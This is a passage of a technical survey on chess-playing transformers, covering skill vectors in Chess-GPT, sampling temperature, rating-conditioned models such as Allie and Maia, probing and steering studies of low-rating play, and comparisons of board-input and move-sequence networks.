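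In *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen reports that the skill vector restored about half of the lost strength. The 16-layer model regained 26.5 of the 52.9 points its score had lost, and the 8-layer model regained 15.6 of 33.9. The rest of the loss could come from the crudeness of the vector or from real difficulty with unfamiliar positions, and Karvonen says the results can't distinguish between these explanations.

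Difficulty with unfamiliar positions is a serious alternative explanation for Chess-GPT's losses after random moves, since random openings also made Balogh and Jelasity's Lichess model fail more often. Some of these losses may also come from illegal moves, and the skill vector may work partly by reducing them. Karvonen did not report the legal-move rate for each condition, which would show how much illegal moves matter.

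A stronger test would use a move history that looks like weak play but leads to an ordinary position. For example, `g1f3 g8f6 f3g1 f6g8` returns the board to the starting position. If the model plays worse after such pointless moves and the vector restores its strength, the history must have caused the drop, since the position is familiar.

Leela Chess Zero, a strong engine whose network receives the board position as input, offers a partial parallel. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) found that in some puzzles the network's middle layers favour the winning move, but later layers replace it with another. Steering against the network's preferences recovered the solution in 71.7% of these puzzles. So a chess network can find a better move than the one it plays, though the cause here appears to be a preference for safe moves rather than an estimate of the players' strength.

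### Do random openings even out the score?

Some readers of the work objected that random openings may pull every player's score towards 50%. A strong player who would usually score 70% might score only 60% from a random position, because the random moves have already partly decided the game. A score of 43.2% would then be closer to the model's full ability than it seems.

A pull towards 50% can't explain the original drop, because it could reduce a score of 69.6% to 60% or 55%, but not to 16.7%. This objection applies only to the estimate of how much ability the vector restored.

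Matches between different levels of Stockfish also give little support for a general pull. Each match had 5,000 games at 0.01 seconds a move. The table shows the stronger level's score, with an uncertainty of about one point.

| Match | Normal start (%) | 20 random moves (%) | 40 random moves (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 against level 0 | 81.2 | 81.2 | 77.9 |
| Level 15 against level 9 | 65.5 | 72.8 | 67.5 |

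Twenty random moves made no difference in the first match and helped the stronger side in the second. But the stronger side always played White, which may give it an extra advantage in a random position.

The experiment lacks a control in which a player of Chess-GPT's strength, whose moves don't depend on the game's history, plays level 0 from the same random positions. Stockfish level 1 would be a good choice because its advantage over level 0 is almost the same as Chess-GPT's 144 points. If level 1 also scored about 70% after random moves, the whole drop in Chess-GPT's score would be due to the model rather than the random positions. If level 1 scored 60%, the vector would have restored more than half of the score that could be restored.

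Each random position should also be played from both sides, because 20 random moves can leave one player far ahead. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) compares chess transformers this way, using 100 fixed openings and swapping the colours.

### Sampling temperature

Temperature changes a model's play without changing its activations. It controls how strongly the program favours likely tokens when it samples. At temperature $\tau$, a token with probability $q_i$ gets the new probability

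$$\frac{q_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j q_j^{1/\tau}}$$

At $\tau = 1$ nothing changes, and near zero the program almost always picks the most likely token.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues used low sampling temperatures to make models play better than the people whose games they learned from. The idea is that different players make different mistakes. Suppose a position has one good move and two blunders. Two players each find the good move 40% of the time, but one otherwise plays the first blunder and the other plays the second. A model trained equally on both and sampled at $\tau = 1$ plays the good move 40% of the time and each blunder 30%, so it finds the good move no more often than either player. At $\tau = 0.5$ it plays the good move 47% of the time, and near zero almost 100%.

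The researchers prove that low temperature is necessary in their simplified setting, where the model learns the exact average of $k$ players. If $R(f_i)$ is the average quality of player $i$'s moves, then

$$R(\bar{f}) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

Imitation at $\tau = 1$ averages over the players, so it can't beat the best of them. Sampling at a low temperature can beat the best player if the most common move is often a good one. It fails in positions where most players make the same mistake, because the model then repeats that mistake every time.

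To test this, the team trained 50-million-parameter models, one character at a time, on the PGN text of Lichess games whose players were rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. At $\tau = 0.001$, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 reached ratings of around 1500. The model capped at 1500 did not surpass its cap.

Each rating comes from only 300 games, 100 against each of Stockfish levels 1, 3 and 5. By the Elo formula, 300 games determine a rating near 1500 to within about 55 points, and the uncertainty in Stockfish's own Lichess rating adds to that error. The first two models exceeded their caps by roughly 500 and 200 points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the result.

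Stockfish's evaluations show where the improvement came from in the model capped at 1000:

| Temperature | Average chance of winning (%) | Move matches Stockfish's first choice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37.8 | 22.6 |
| 0.75 | 38.8 | 25.1 |
| 0.001 | 40.0 | 29.6 |

Winning chances rose by only 2.15 points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. Most of the benefit seems to come from avoiding errors at a few important moments.

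The team suggests that the 1500 model failed because its training games were less varied. They measured variety by the spread of players' moves in common positions, and found that variety fell as the cap rose. However, most positions after move 16 occur only once in the data, so the measure mainly covers openings and some endgames. Three models are also too few to establish the cause.

Later studies have used these models, but none appears to have repeated the rating test. Badanin's model, CHSM8, played 200 games against each of several public models, with both sides restricted to legal moves. It was 363 Elo points stronger than the 1500-capped model and 166 stronger than the 16-layer Chess-GPT, which puts Chess-GPT about 200 points ahead of the capped model. This is consistent with *Transcendence*, because the 1500 model is the one that failed to beat its cap. The ratings of the players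 in the training games may not explain the whole gap, since the published settings imply that Chess-GPT processed about five times as many characters in training.

Temperature would be a useful control for the skill vector. Lowering it favours the token a model already ranks first, while a vector can change the ranking. No study appears to have compared the two on one model, or tested whether a vector still helps when the model always plays its most likely move.

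### Rating labels in the text

Researchers can also give a model information about the players' strength. *The Chess Transformer* (2020) did this early on by starting some training lines with the result and both players' ratings, followed by the moves. Carlini applied the same idea to a general-purpose language model by prompting it with a game record that named two of the best players in history, rated 2900 and 2800.

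A label helps only if the model has learned to use it. *ChessGPT* (2023), which describes a 2.8-billion-parameter language model unrelated to Karvonen's, tested this by asking the model for moves at four rating levels. It scored each move by how often that move led to a win in the data. Random moves scored about 50.

| Rating in the prompt | Move score |
|---|---|
| 700–1000 | 59.4 ± 1.0 |
| 1200–1500 | 58.9 ± 0.9 |
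| 1700–2000 | 59.6 ± 1.0 |
| 2700–3000 | 59.8 ± 1.0 |

The differences are within the margin of error. The researchers suggest that the model learned an average way of playing for all ratings because its training did not emphasise the label enough.

Labels can work much better when the designers build them into the input. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a model called Allie on 91 million fast Lichess games, each preceded by a label for each player's rating. For a player with rating $k$, the label is a mixture of two learned vectors:

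$$e_k = \gamma\, e_{\text{weak}} + (1 - \gamma)\, e_{\text{strong}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{3000 - k}{2500}$$

A 1750 player gets an equal mixture of $e_{\text{weak}}$ and $e_{\text{strong}}$. Raising the rating moves the label along the direction $e_{\text{strong}} - e_{\text{weak}}$, so Allie in effect has a skill vector built into its input. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* notes that Maia-3, which receives the board, has a similar straight-line rating input.

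Allie and a comparison system played 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess. The table gives Allie's estimated rating against opponents at the two ends of the scale.

| Version of Allie | Against 1100-rated players | Against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|
| Label matches the opponent, moves sampled at $\tau = 1$ | 1134 | 2136 |
| Label fixed at 2500, most likely move | 1799 | 2260 |
| Label matches the opponent, with search | 1196 | 2528 |

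Changing the rating label moved the sampled version's strength by about 1,000 points, far more than the skill vector added to Chess-GPT. But a label of 2500 produced play of only about 2136. Choosing the most likely move raised this by 124 points, and a small search, which calculated more in positions where people usually think longer, closed the rest of the gap. This suggests that a model can predict a strong player's usual moves and still lack the calculation to play at that level.

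The second row also shows that Elo estimates can depend on the opponents. The same version, with the same label, was rated 1799 against weak players and 2260 against strong ones. Karvonen's conversions all come from games against a single weak opponent, so a 230-point gain there might not be 230 points against a better player.

### Choosing the training games

The most direct way to change a model's strength is to train it on different players' games. The ten grandmaster copies of Chess-GPT in *Mixture of Masters* scored between 57.8% and 65.6% against Stockfish level 0, compared with 54.1% for the original, a gain of about 26 to 84 Elo points. The skill vector's gain of 23 points from the normal start is close to the low end of that range, but the two tests treat illegal moves differently.

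Further training on strong games doesn't always help. Badanin first trained CHSM8 on games in which both players were rated at least 1800, and it reached 1837 on Stockfish's scale. Training it further on 26 million games by players rated 2200 or more raised it to 1890. Badanin then trained 14 copies, each on one top player's games, and none gained or lost more than about 40 points. The copy trained on Hikaru Nakamura's games fell to 1850. The grandmasters' games may have helped Chess-GPT more because it had learned from players of every level, while CHSM8 had learned mostly from strong ones.

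## What changes inside a model that is told the player's rating?

The Maia models take a board position and a player's rating and predict the move a human of that rating would play. Changing only the rating changes one Maia model's moves a great deal, but simple facts about the position stay about as easy to read from its activations. In another Maia model, a higher rating increases the influence of the deeper layers on each move. These findings apply only in part to Chess-GPT, which has to infer the player's strength from the game itself.

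### How the rating enters the Maia models

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced the first Maia, a set of nine networks, each trained on games by players near a different rating between 1100 and 1900. Because the networks were trained separately, their predictions were not very consistent across ratings. In one puzzle, the 1100 network found a checkmate that the 1700 network missed.

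*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the original set of Maia models with a single network that takes both players' ratings as input. Its probability for the best move rose with every step up in rating in 27% of positions, compared with 1% for the original set.

Maia-2 first runs the board through convolutional layers, which produce eight feature maps, each a grid covering the whole board. Each map becomes one token, and two transformer blocks process the eight tokens. The rating enters through attention. A head computes a query vector and a key vector for every token, and the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ depends on the dot product of $i$'s query and $j$'s key. Maia-2 sorts ratings into 11 categories, from below 1100 to 2000 and above, and learns a vector of 128 numbers for each. It then changes the queries:

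$$Q^* = Q + (e_a \oplus e_o)\,W^*$$

Here $e_a$ and $e_o$ are the vectors for the player to move and the opponent, $\oplus$ joins them end to end, and $W^*$ is a learned matrix. All eight queries receive the same addition. If $s$ is the added vector, the score for tokens $i$ and $j$ becomes

$$(q_i + s) \cdot k_j = q_i \cdot k_j + s \cdot k_j$$

The second term is the same for every $i$, so in the first block, changing the rating raises or lowers every token's attention to a given feature map.

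Changing the player's own rating altered the predicted move in up to 22% of positions, compared with up to 6% for the opponent's rating.

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, Maia-3, which uses one token for each square. Its rating input is the same kind of mixture as Allie's, $e_k = \gamma\, e_{\text{weak}} + (1 - \gamma)\, e_{\text{strong}}$, but with endpoints at 0 and 5000 instead of 500 and 3000, so $\gamma = (5000 - k)/5000$.

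A rating of 700 gives $\gamma = 0.86$, and a rating of 2500 gives $\gamma = 0.5$. The network attaches the vectors for both players to each of the 64 square tokens before the first layer.

| | Maia-2 | Maia-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 8 feature maps | 64 squares |
| Rating | One of 11 learned vectors | A point between two learned vectors |
| Where the rating enters | Attention queries in both blocks | Every input token |
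| Earlier positions in the input | None | Seven |
| Training games (Lichess) | Rapid | Blitz |

Tang and colleagues chose categories because they think players' behaviour does not change in proportion to their rating. Zhang and colleagues chose a straight line for Allie because few games exist for any single rating, and because a line keeps a 5-point gap much smaller than a 500-point gap. A straight-line input can still produce uneven changes in behaviour, because the layers that process it are nonlinear.

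The most detailed study of how a rating affects a network's knowledge used CSSLab's Maia-2, although the model's code page now recommends Maia-3 for new projects.

### Does a low rating remove facts about the position?

A network that plays like a beginner might represent less about the position, or it might represent the same things and use them differently. *Playing Dumb*, published in November 2026, tests these two explanations on Maia-2. The team looked for positions where the model predicts a poor move at low ratings, then switches to the engine's best move at some higher rating and keeps predicting it at all ratings above that. They kept those where the move predicted at the lowest rating was a blunder, meaning it cut the estimated chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. About 1.15 million positions qualified.

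They also wrote programs that label a position for 172 yes-or-no concepts. Of these, 128 concern threats on a single square, such as whether the player to move has a piece on e4 with more attackers than defenders. The others cover forks, pins, king and queen safety, and features such as a pair of bishops. In 93.6% of the chosen positions, the high-rating move dealt with at least one concept that the low-rating move failed to deal with.

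The team trained a linear probe for each combination of concept, rating and transformer block. Each probe was trained on equal numbers of positions with and without the concept, so guessing would score 50%. The team used the same positions at every rating.

| Test | After block 1 (%) | After block 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained and tested at the same rating | 96.0 | 95.9 |
| Probe tested at a different rating | 95.6 | 95.4 |
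| Probe from the highest rating, tested at the lowest | 93.2 | 92.8 |
| Probe from the lowest rating, tested at the highest | 94.7 | 94.3 |

For a typical concept, accuracy varied across the 11 ratings with a standard deviation of only 0.57 points. Probes from one rating work at the others, so the network stores the concepts in nearly the same directions at every rating. The small losses in the last two rows show that the activations shift somewhat with rating.

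Part of this result is unsurprising given Maia-2's design. The rating does not affect the eight tokens that enter the first block, and each block adds its output to the tokens. Facts computed by the convolutional layers are therefore equally present at every rating when they enter the first block, and the probes would fail only if the two blocks obscured them.

The result also depends on which concepts are probed. Tang and colleagues probed the same network in 2024 and found that two of the 172 concepts, whether the player has two bishops and whether the player can capture the enemy queen, were equally readable at every rating. But Stockfish's evaluation of the position was easier to read at higher ratings, once the rating had entered through attention. It was also less readable after the attention blocks than before them, which Tang and colleagues suggest may be an adjustment for human imperfection.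 *Identifying Concepts Used by Human-Like Neural Network Chess Engines* likewise reports that many concepts become easier to read as the level of play that a network imitates rises.

Together, the probes suggest that a low rating leaves the network's knowledge of simple board facts intact but weakens its judgement of who stands better. *Playing Dumb* did not test that kind of judgement, because all its concepts follow from the current position without any search. It leaves planning over several moves to future work.

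### Can the stronger move be recovered?

The probes show that the facts are readable at low ratings, but they do not show whether those facts are enough to find the better move. To test this, the team froze everything except the network's output layer, a single linear map from 1,024 numbers to one score per move. This layer holds 8.2% of the parameters, and the original network uses the same output layer for every rating.

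They trained a new output layer for each of 71 concepts that had at least 500 suitable positions. They trained these layers across all 11 ratings to predict the best move, which the network already finds at its highest rating.

They also edited the network without retraining it. With a sparse autoencoder, they found the features that best signal a concept and multiplied their strength by 2 to 20. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen features. The table gives the share of held-out positions where the network chose the best move.

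| Rating given | Original (%) | Random features (%) | Concept features (%) | New output layer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4 | 16.3 | 42.7 | 82.8 |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3 | 45.6 | 57.3 | 85.4 |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1 | 62.9 | 69.8 | 87.0 |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9 | 78.1 | 81.9 | 88.3 |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4 | 89.4 | 90.7 | 91.2 |

A new output layer can only reweight numbers that are already in the activations, so the low-rating activations must contain most of the information needed to find these moves. Amplifying concept features recovered less than the new output layer did, but it worked far better than amplifying random features. Amplifying the concept features also changed the probes' accuracy by less than one point on average.

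The most informative variant trained the new layers only on activations from the highest rating. These layers still found the best move 80.0% of the time at ratings below 1200, so the part of the activations that identifies the best move must be similar at high and low ratings.

The team tested only positions where the original network blunders at the lowest rating setting and finds the best move at the highest. It scores 0% at the lowest setting by construction, so the 14.4% comes entirely from the other setting in that band, 1100 to 1199. Tang and colleagues found a clean switch from a worse move to the best one in only about 22% of ordinary positions, and the study excludes positions that Maia-2 gets wrong at every rating. The rise to 82.8% shows that the network can recover moves it would find at a higher rating, but not that a low setting hides strong play in general.

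The new output layers are also specific to their concepts. When the team applied a layer trained for one concept to positions about other concepts, it did worse on average than the original layer in every rating band from 1200 upward, so the training had not simply produced a better all-round player. However, the tester has to choose the right layer for each position, and that choice is itself a hint. A layer for threats to e4 is trained only on positions where the best move deals with such a threat, so it could gain accuracy just by favouring moves of the piece on that square. Training a layer that only adds a fixed bonus to each move's original score, whatever the activations, would measure how much this hint helps. Using a single new output layer for all the concepts would remove the hint.

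The edits to concept features have the same weakness, because the team chose which features to edit, how many and how strongly separately for each concept. Editing random features controls for the disturbance an edit causes, but not for the hint.

The results are evidence against the idea that Maia-2 plays badly at low ratings because it no longer represents threats, forks and pins. The rating seems to change how much these facts affect the choice of move. The output layer is the same for every rating, so the rating must change the activations that reach it in a way that leads to a worse move. The team does not claim to have found where that change happens.

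They also conclude that testing an AI system under only one condition can understate what it can do. They add that their results don't establish that language models use the same mechanism or that weak answers are deliberate.

### Which layers matter as the rating rises

Maia-2's two transformer blocks leave little room to ask at what depth a rating takes effect. David Litman of the Salk Institute studied this in a version of Maia-3 with 23 million parameters and eight layers, numbered 0 to 7, with 16 attention heads each. The paper, *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, appeared in September 2026. The procedure was:

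1. Take a position and one move in it, such as a knight move that attacks the king and queen at once (a fork).
2. Set the rating and record the network's raw score for that move.
3. Subtract one head's output from the residual stream and record how much the score changes.
4. Repeat this for all 128 heads at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500.

Let $m_l$ be the total size of the changes, ignoring their signs, from the heads in layer $l$. The average depth of the heads that matter is then

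$$\text{centre of mass} = \frac{\sum_{l=0}^{7} l\, m_l}{\sum_{l=0}^{7} m_l}$$

If removing heads in layers 2 and 6 changed the score by 1 each and no other heads mattered, the centre would be at layer 4. If removing the layer 6 heads changed the score by 3 instead, the centre would move to layer 5, even though layer 2 mattered as much as before.

Litman tested forks by four types of piece, and for each type the centre moved deeper at every one of the 18 steps in rating. The table shows the total shift, in layers, between ratings of 700 and 2500 for the fork and for two other moves in the same kind of position. The fork column uses only positions where the fork was the network's first choice at every rating.

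| Forking piece | Fork | Best other move | Blunder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Bishop | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Knight | 0.88 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Rook | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

The last two columns test whether the shift only reflects the network's greater confidence in strong moves at higher ratings. As the rating rose, the probability of the best other move fell from 0.13–0.15 to 0.06–0.09, but its centre still moved deeper. The same was true of blunders, defined here as the network's favourite moves that leave a piece free to capture. Some of the deepening is therefore general, with an additional amount for forks.

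Litman also checked the result without removing any heads, by applying the network's output step after each layer. A fork reached 75% of its final score at a later layer when the rating was higher.

Equal steps along the linear rating input produce unequal changes inside the model. For knight forks, the first 100 rating points moved the centre by 0.169 layers and the last 100 by 0.013, and more than half of the shift came between 700 and 1100.

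The behavior of single heads helps to explain the movement. One head in layer 2 contributed about equally to forks at every rating. Two heads in layers 5 and 7 became four to eight times more important for knight forks as the rating rose, and at 2500 they accounted for 30% of the total effect. The network seems to add computation in deeper layers at high ratings while keeping the early computation, which is compatible with the stable probe results from Maia-2. Researchers could connect the two findings by running the 172 concept probes on every layer of Maia-3.

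In an earlier post, *When Does a Chess Transformer See a Knight Fork?*, Litman had predicted the opposite, that tactics would appear in earlier layers as the rating rose. That prediction was reasonable because a feature computed early is available to more of the later layers. Litman compares the actual result to evidence that human experts plan further ahead. The comparison is loose, because computing a tactic in a later layer is not the same as calculating more moves ahead. Checkmates in one, two and three moves shifted by similar amounts relative to other moves in the same positions.

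Removing a head shows that it matters for a move, but not what it does. Litman had learned this from a smaller Maia-3 with 5 million parameters. *Fork Around and Find Out Part 3* (2026) showed that one head in that model raised the scores of knight moves that made real threats and lowered those of pointless ones. It had first looked like a fork detector, because removing it lowered the scores of knight forks by 2.78 on average, while removing any other head in the layer changed them by no more than 0.14. But it had almost no effect on forks by pawns. The centre of mass ignores signs, so it counts a head that supports a move and a head that opposes it equally. It could move deeper because later heads do more to raise a move's score, or because they do more to lower it.

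### A stated rating and an inferred one

A rating input allows a cleaner experiment than any on Chess-GPT. In a Maia model, researchers can keep the weights and the position fixed and change only the rating, so any difference in the activations comes from the rating. In a move-string model such as Chess-GPT, the evidence about skill is in the same moves that determine the position, so replacing strong moves with weak ones usually changes the board too. Skill vectors avoid this by leaving the moves unchanged, but they are averages over different games, and it is less clear that they change only the estimate of skill.

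The Maia results cannot show whether a model trained on move strings estimates player strength, or in which layers it would do so. Maia-3 receives an exact rating before its first layer, so every layer can respond to it. Chess-GPT has to infer strength gradually and uncertainly from the moves, and Karvonen's probes predicted skill most accurately from the output of the last layer. In this kind of transformer, each layer attends only to the previous layer's outputs, so an estimate completed in a late layer cannot reach the early layers, even on later moves. If Chess-GPT's estimate forms that late, it could not affect the middle layers as the rating does in Maia-3. However, a rougher estimate might exist earlier, and weaker probe scores in the middle layers would not rule it out.

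Maia-3 could help to compare the stated rating with evidence of skill from the game, because the seven earlier positions in its input can also reveal skill. Monroe and colleagues found that adding these positions substantially improved its predictions, and they suggest that players' past choices reveal their plans and weaknesses. A researcher could keep the current position and the stated rating fixed and replace the earlier positions with ones that contain a blunder. If the predicted moves became weaker, the network would be inferring strength from the game even though it had been given a rating.

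Allie is even closer to Chess-GPT, because it reads moves rather than the board. Its weights are also public. One could train a second copy on the same games without the rating labels, build a skill vector from its activations, and compare that vector's effect in a given position with the effect of changing Allie's label. Similar effects would suggest that the copy had learned to infer roughly the information the label provides. No one appears to have done this, so the link between the two kinds of model remains an analogy.

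## How do move-string models compare in strength with networks that see the board?

The strongest networks that receive the board play far better than any move-string model, but the input is only one reason. Most of these networks also learn from an engine instead of people, and some calculate ahead during play. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* offers the most direct comparison of the two inputs. Its board-trained networks were 630 to 680 Elo points stronger than its move-trained one, although other differences between the models probably explain part of the gap.

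### Input, training target and search

Chess-GPT has to work out the position from the moves, it learns from human players, and it never calculates ahead. These limits are independent. For example, Maia receives the board but can still imitate beginners, and a network that reads only moves can learn from an engine's games.

Two more networks take the board as input. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained one on Stockfish's evaluations in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. Monroe and colleagues built the other, Leela-CF, for the engine Leela Chess Zero.

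| Network | Input | What it learns to predict | Search during play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess-GPT | Moves | Human moves | No |
| Allie | Moves and ratings | Human moves | Optional |
| Maia-3 | Board, seven earlier positions, ratings | Human moves | No |
| Move-trained network in *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* | Moves | Moves in engine games | No |
| Ruoss and colleagues | Board | Stockfish's evaluations | No |
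| Leela-CF | Board, seven earlier positions | Moves and results of Leela's games against itself | Optional |

A rating gap between two networks is good evidence about the effect of the input only if the networks match in the last two columns. Chess-GPT and the network of Ruoss and colleagues differ in both input and training target, so the large gap between them doesn't show how much seeing the board adds to playing strength.

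### A network trained on Stockfish's evaluations

Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to know how much of a search program's judgement a network can reproduce without searching. An earlier version of their paper was titled *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. They had Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in every position from 10 million Lichess games, with a limit of 50 milliseconds per move. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations and took about 8,900 days of computing time.

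Stockfish scores positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The researchers converted a score $c$ into a chance of winning:

$$\text{win \%} = \frac{100}{1 + e^{-0.00368208\,c}}$$

An advantage of one pawn ($c = 100$) gives 59%. The network reads the FEN line, padded to a fixed length of 77 tokens, and treats each of the 1,968 possible UCI moves as a single item. The team compared three training targets:

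- **Action value.** The network reads a position and one move, and predicts the chance of winning after that move as one of 128 ranges. To play, a program runs the network on every legal move and picks the one with the highest expected value.
- **State value.** The network reads only a position and predicts the chance of winning from it. To play, a program tries each legal move and picks the one that leaves the opponent worst off.
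- **Behavioural cloning.** The network reads a position and predicts Stockfish's best move. To play, a program picks the most probable move.

Behavioural cloning is the closest of these to what a move-string model learns, and it gave the weakest results in a test with small networks of about 9 million parameters.

| Training target | Puzzles solved (%) | Agreement with Stockfish's best move (%) |
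|---|---|---|
| Action value | 83.3 | 63.0 |
| State value | 77.5 | 58.5 |
| Behavioural cloning | 65.7 | 56.7 |

Much of the difference between the three targets comes from the amount of data. A position has about 30 legal moves, so it supplies about 30 examples for the action-value target and only one for each of the other two. A further test that gave all three targets the same number of examples largely confirmed this.

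The action-value and state-value methods consider only the legal moves that a program lists for them, so their ratings don't show whether the network has learned the rules. The state-value method also looks one move ahead, because the program computes the position after each move.

The researchers used the action-value target for their main networks, the largest of which has 270 million parameters. They ran a tournament with 400 games between each pair of players and tested each player on 10,000 Lichess puzzles. A puzzle counted as solved only if every move was correct. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in the training data, so memorisation can't explain the scores.

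| Player | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues, 9 million parameters | 2025 | 88.9 |
| Ruoss and colleagues, 136 million | 2259 | 94.5 |
| Ruoss and colleagues, 270 million | 2299 | 95.4 |
| AlphaZero, value network only | 1992 | 82.0 |
| AlphaZero with search | 2470 | 95.6 |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network only | 2418 | 95.9 |
| Leela Chess Zero with search | 2858 | 99.6 |
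| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 | 99.8 |

AlphaZero is a DeepMind engine that learned by playing against itself, and Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine built on the same method. The largest network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which the researchers describe as grandmaster level. But in the tournament, it was 412 points below Stockfish, which supplied its training labels.

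### What search adds

The table shows the effect of search by listing AlphaZero and Leela both with and without it. Both use Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible continuations and uses the network's predictions to decide which branches to explore. With 400 steps of this search per move, AlphaZero gained 478 points over its value network alone, and Leela gained 440. In both engines, this modest search added more than the 274 points that separate the smallest and largest networks of Ruoss and colleagues.

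Their network also had a little help from search in its games on Lichess. Stockfish reports a forced checkmate as a number of moves, but the researchers labelled all such positions as a 100% chance of winning, so the network couldn't distinguish a mate in three from a mate in five. In one game it chose the slower mate. It also had no memory of its plan, so it could switch between winning moves until it drew or even lost. To prevent this, a program checked whether the network rated its top five moves above 99%. If Stockfish confirmed this, the program played the move Stockfish rated highest among them. This help came only in positions that were already won, so it probably accounts for a small part of the rating.

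Language models can also search, and *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) compares two ways to do it. In external search, the model guides a tree search that a separate program runs. In internal search, the model writes out the tree of possible continuations as text before it chooses a move. Search significantly improved the model's play in chess and three other games.

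### Boards against move sequences

*Causal Masking on Spatial Data* tested the input more directly, by training networks on engine moves in both formats. Two of the networks share the 50-million-parameter design of Karvonen's larger Chess-GPT:

- The move-trained network reads PGN. Its data was about a billion games in which Stockfish at full strength played White against engines rated from 1200 to 3100.
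- The board-trained network reads FEN and predicts Stockfish's best move. Its data was the collection that Ruoss and colleagues had labelled.

The networks also differ in attention. Like Chess-GPT, the move-trained network uses causal attention, in which each token draws only on earlier ones. The board-trained network lets every token draw on every other, since the squares of a board have no natural order. To test whether this difference matters, the researchers further trained a Llama language model with 1.3 billion parameters on FEN, keeping its causal attention.

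| Network | Input | Attention | Agreement with Stockfish's best move (%) | Estimated rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen's design | Moves | Causal | 40 | 2000 |
| Llama | Board | Causal | 58 | 2630 |
| Karvonen's design | Board | All tokens | Just over 60 | 2680 |

A lead of 680 points means an expected score of 98% under the Elo formula. The researchers conclude that it's better to give a causal model the board, despite the limits of its attention, than to turn the board into a sequence of moves. They attribute the gap to the extra work a move-trained network has to do, because it must compute the position before it can judge a move. The probe results for Chess-GPT fit this explanation, since the board is most readable only about three quarters of the way through the layers, which leaves little depth for choosing a move.

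The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. The two main networks learned from different positions, and in the PGN games half of the moves came from weaker engines. The move-trained network's rating of 2000 covers only its games as White. It lost every game as Black, because Black was usually the weaker side in its training data, and its rating over both colours was 1301. Llama's prompt listed the legal moves, so its 99.91% legality is uninformative. Llama is also about 26 times larger than the other two networks and had already trained on ordinary text, so differences between it and them can't be attributed to attention type alone. Each network was trained only once.

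Models that predict human moves offer another comparison, in which the training target is the same whether a model reads moves or sees the board. Monroe and colleagues tested Maia-3, which sees the board, on the 884,049 Lichess positions already used to test Allie, which reads moves. Both models receive the players' ratings.

| Network | Input | Parameters | Human moves predicted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
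| Allie, no search | Moves | 355 million | 55.7 |
| Maia-3, large | Board and seven earlier positions | 79 million | 57.1 |
| Maia-3, small | Board and seven earlier positions | 5 million | 55.4 |
| Small Maia-3 design without history | Board only | 5 million | 54.0 |

Networks that see the board are modestly more accurate than move-string models and much more efficient. The small Maia-3 almost matches Allie with 70 times fewer parameters, though some of that efficiency comes from Maia-3's design rather than its board input.

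Monroe and colleagues suggest that there is a limit to how accurately a model can predict the moves of weak and average players, whose play is simple but inconsistent. For very strong players, Maia-3's lead over earlier networks without search grows to as much as five points, as one would expect if a board-input network has more capacity left for judging difficult moves.

### One token per square

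Maia-3 and Leela-CF use a design that Monroe and colleagues call Chessformer. Each of its 64 tokens represents one square and records which piece, if any, stood there in the current position and in the seven before it. The board always appears from the side of the player to move.

Such a network has to learn how squares relate to each other. In text, nearby tokens usually matter most, but a bishop on a1 attacks h8 if the diagonal is open. Which relationships matter also depends on the position, since a long diagonal is less important when pawns block it. Chessformer's answer is an addition to the attention scores called Geometric Attention Bias. In simplified form, the score that square $i$ gives to square $j$ is

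$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + \sum_t c_t(x)\, T_t[i,j]$$

The first term is the ordinary attention score. In the second, each $T_t$ is a learned 64-by-64 table of bonuses for pairs of squares. The network compresses the whole position $x$ into a short summary and uses it to compute a separate set of weights $c_t(x)$ for each attention head, which mix the tables.

In one example, White has a rook on c1. The ordinary term favours important pieces wherever they are, while the bias favours squares a rook's move away. Together they direct the rook's attention to a pinned black knight on c5.

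To measure the effect of the bias, the team trained small networks that differed only in how they encode position. The network with the new encoding was 83 Elo points stronger than the one with a learned vector for each square, and 43 points stronger than the one with a fixed bonus for each distance and direction. A network with 2.5 million parameters and the new encoding matched one with 3.7 million and the simplest encoding.

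The team then compared Leela-CF, which has 191 million parameters, with earlier networks. None of the players in this table used search.

| Player | Rating | Puzzles solved (%) | Operations per move (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela-CF, most probable move | 2374 | 93.5 | 7.6 |
| Leela-CF, best value over all legal moves | 2466 | 97.2 | 152 |
| Ruoss and colleagues, 270 million parameters | 2299 | 94.2 | 427 |
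| Older convolutional Leela network, best value | 2168 | 92.5 | 249 |

Leela-CF, choosing its most probable move from a single run of the network, was stronger than the network of Ruoss and colleagues and used about one fifty-sixth of the computation. The two networks also learned from different engines, Leela-CF from Leela's search and the other from Stockfish. Ruoss and colleagues weren't trying to build the strongest engine. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), the forerunner of Chessformer, also notes this difference in aims.

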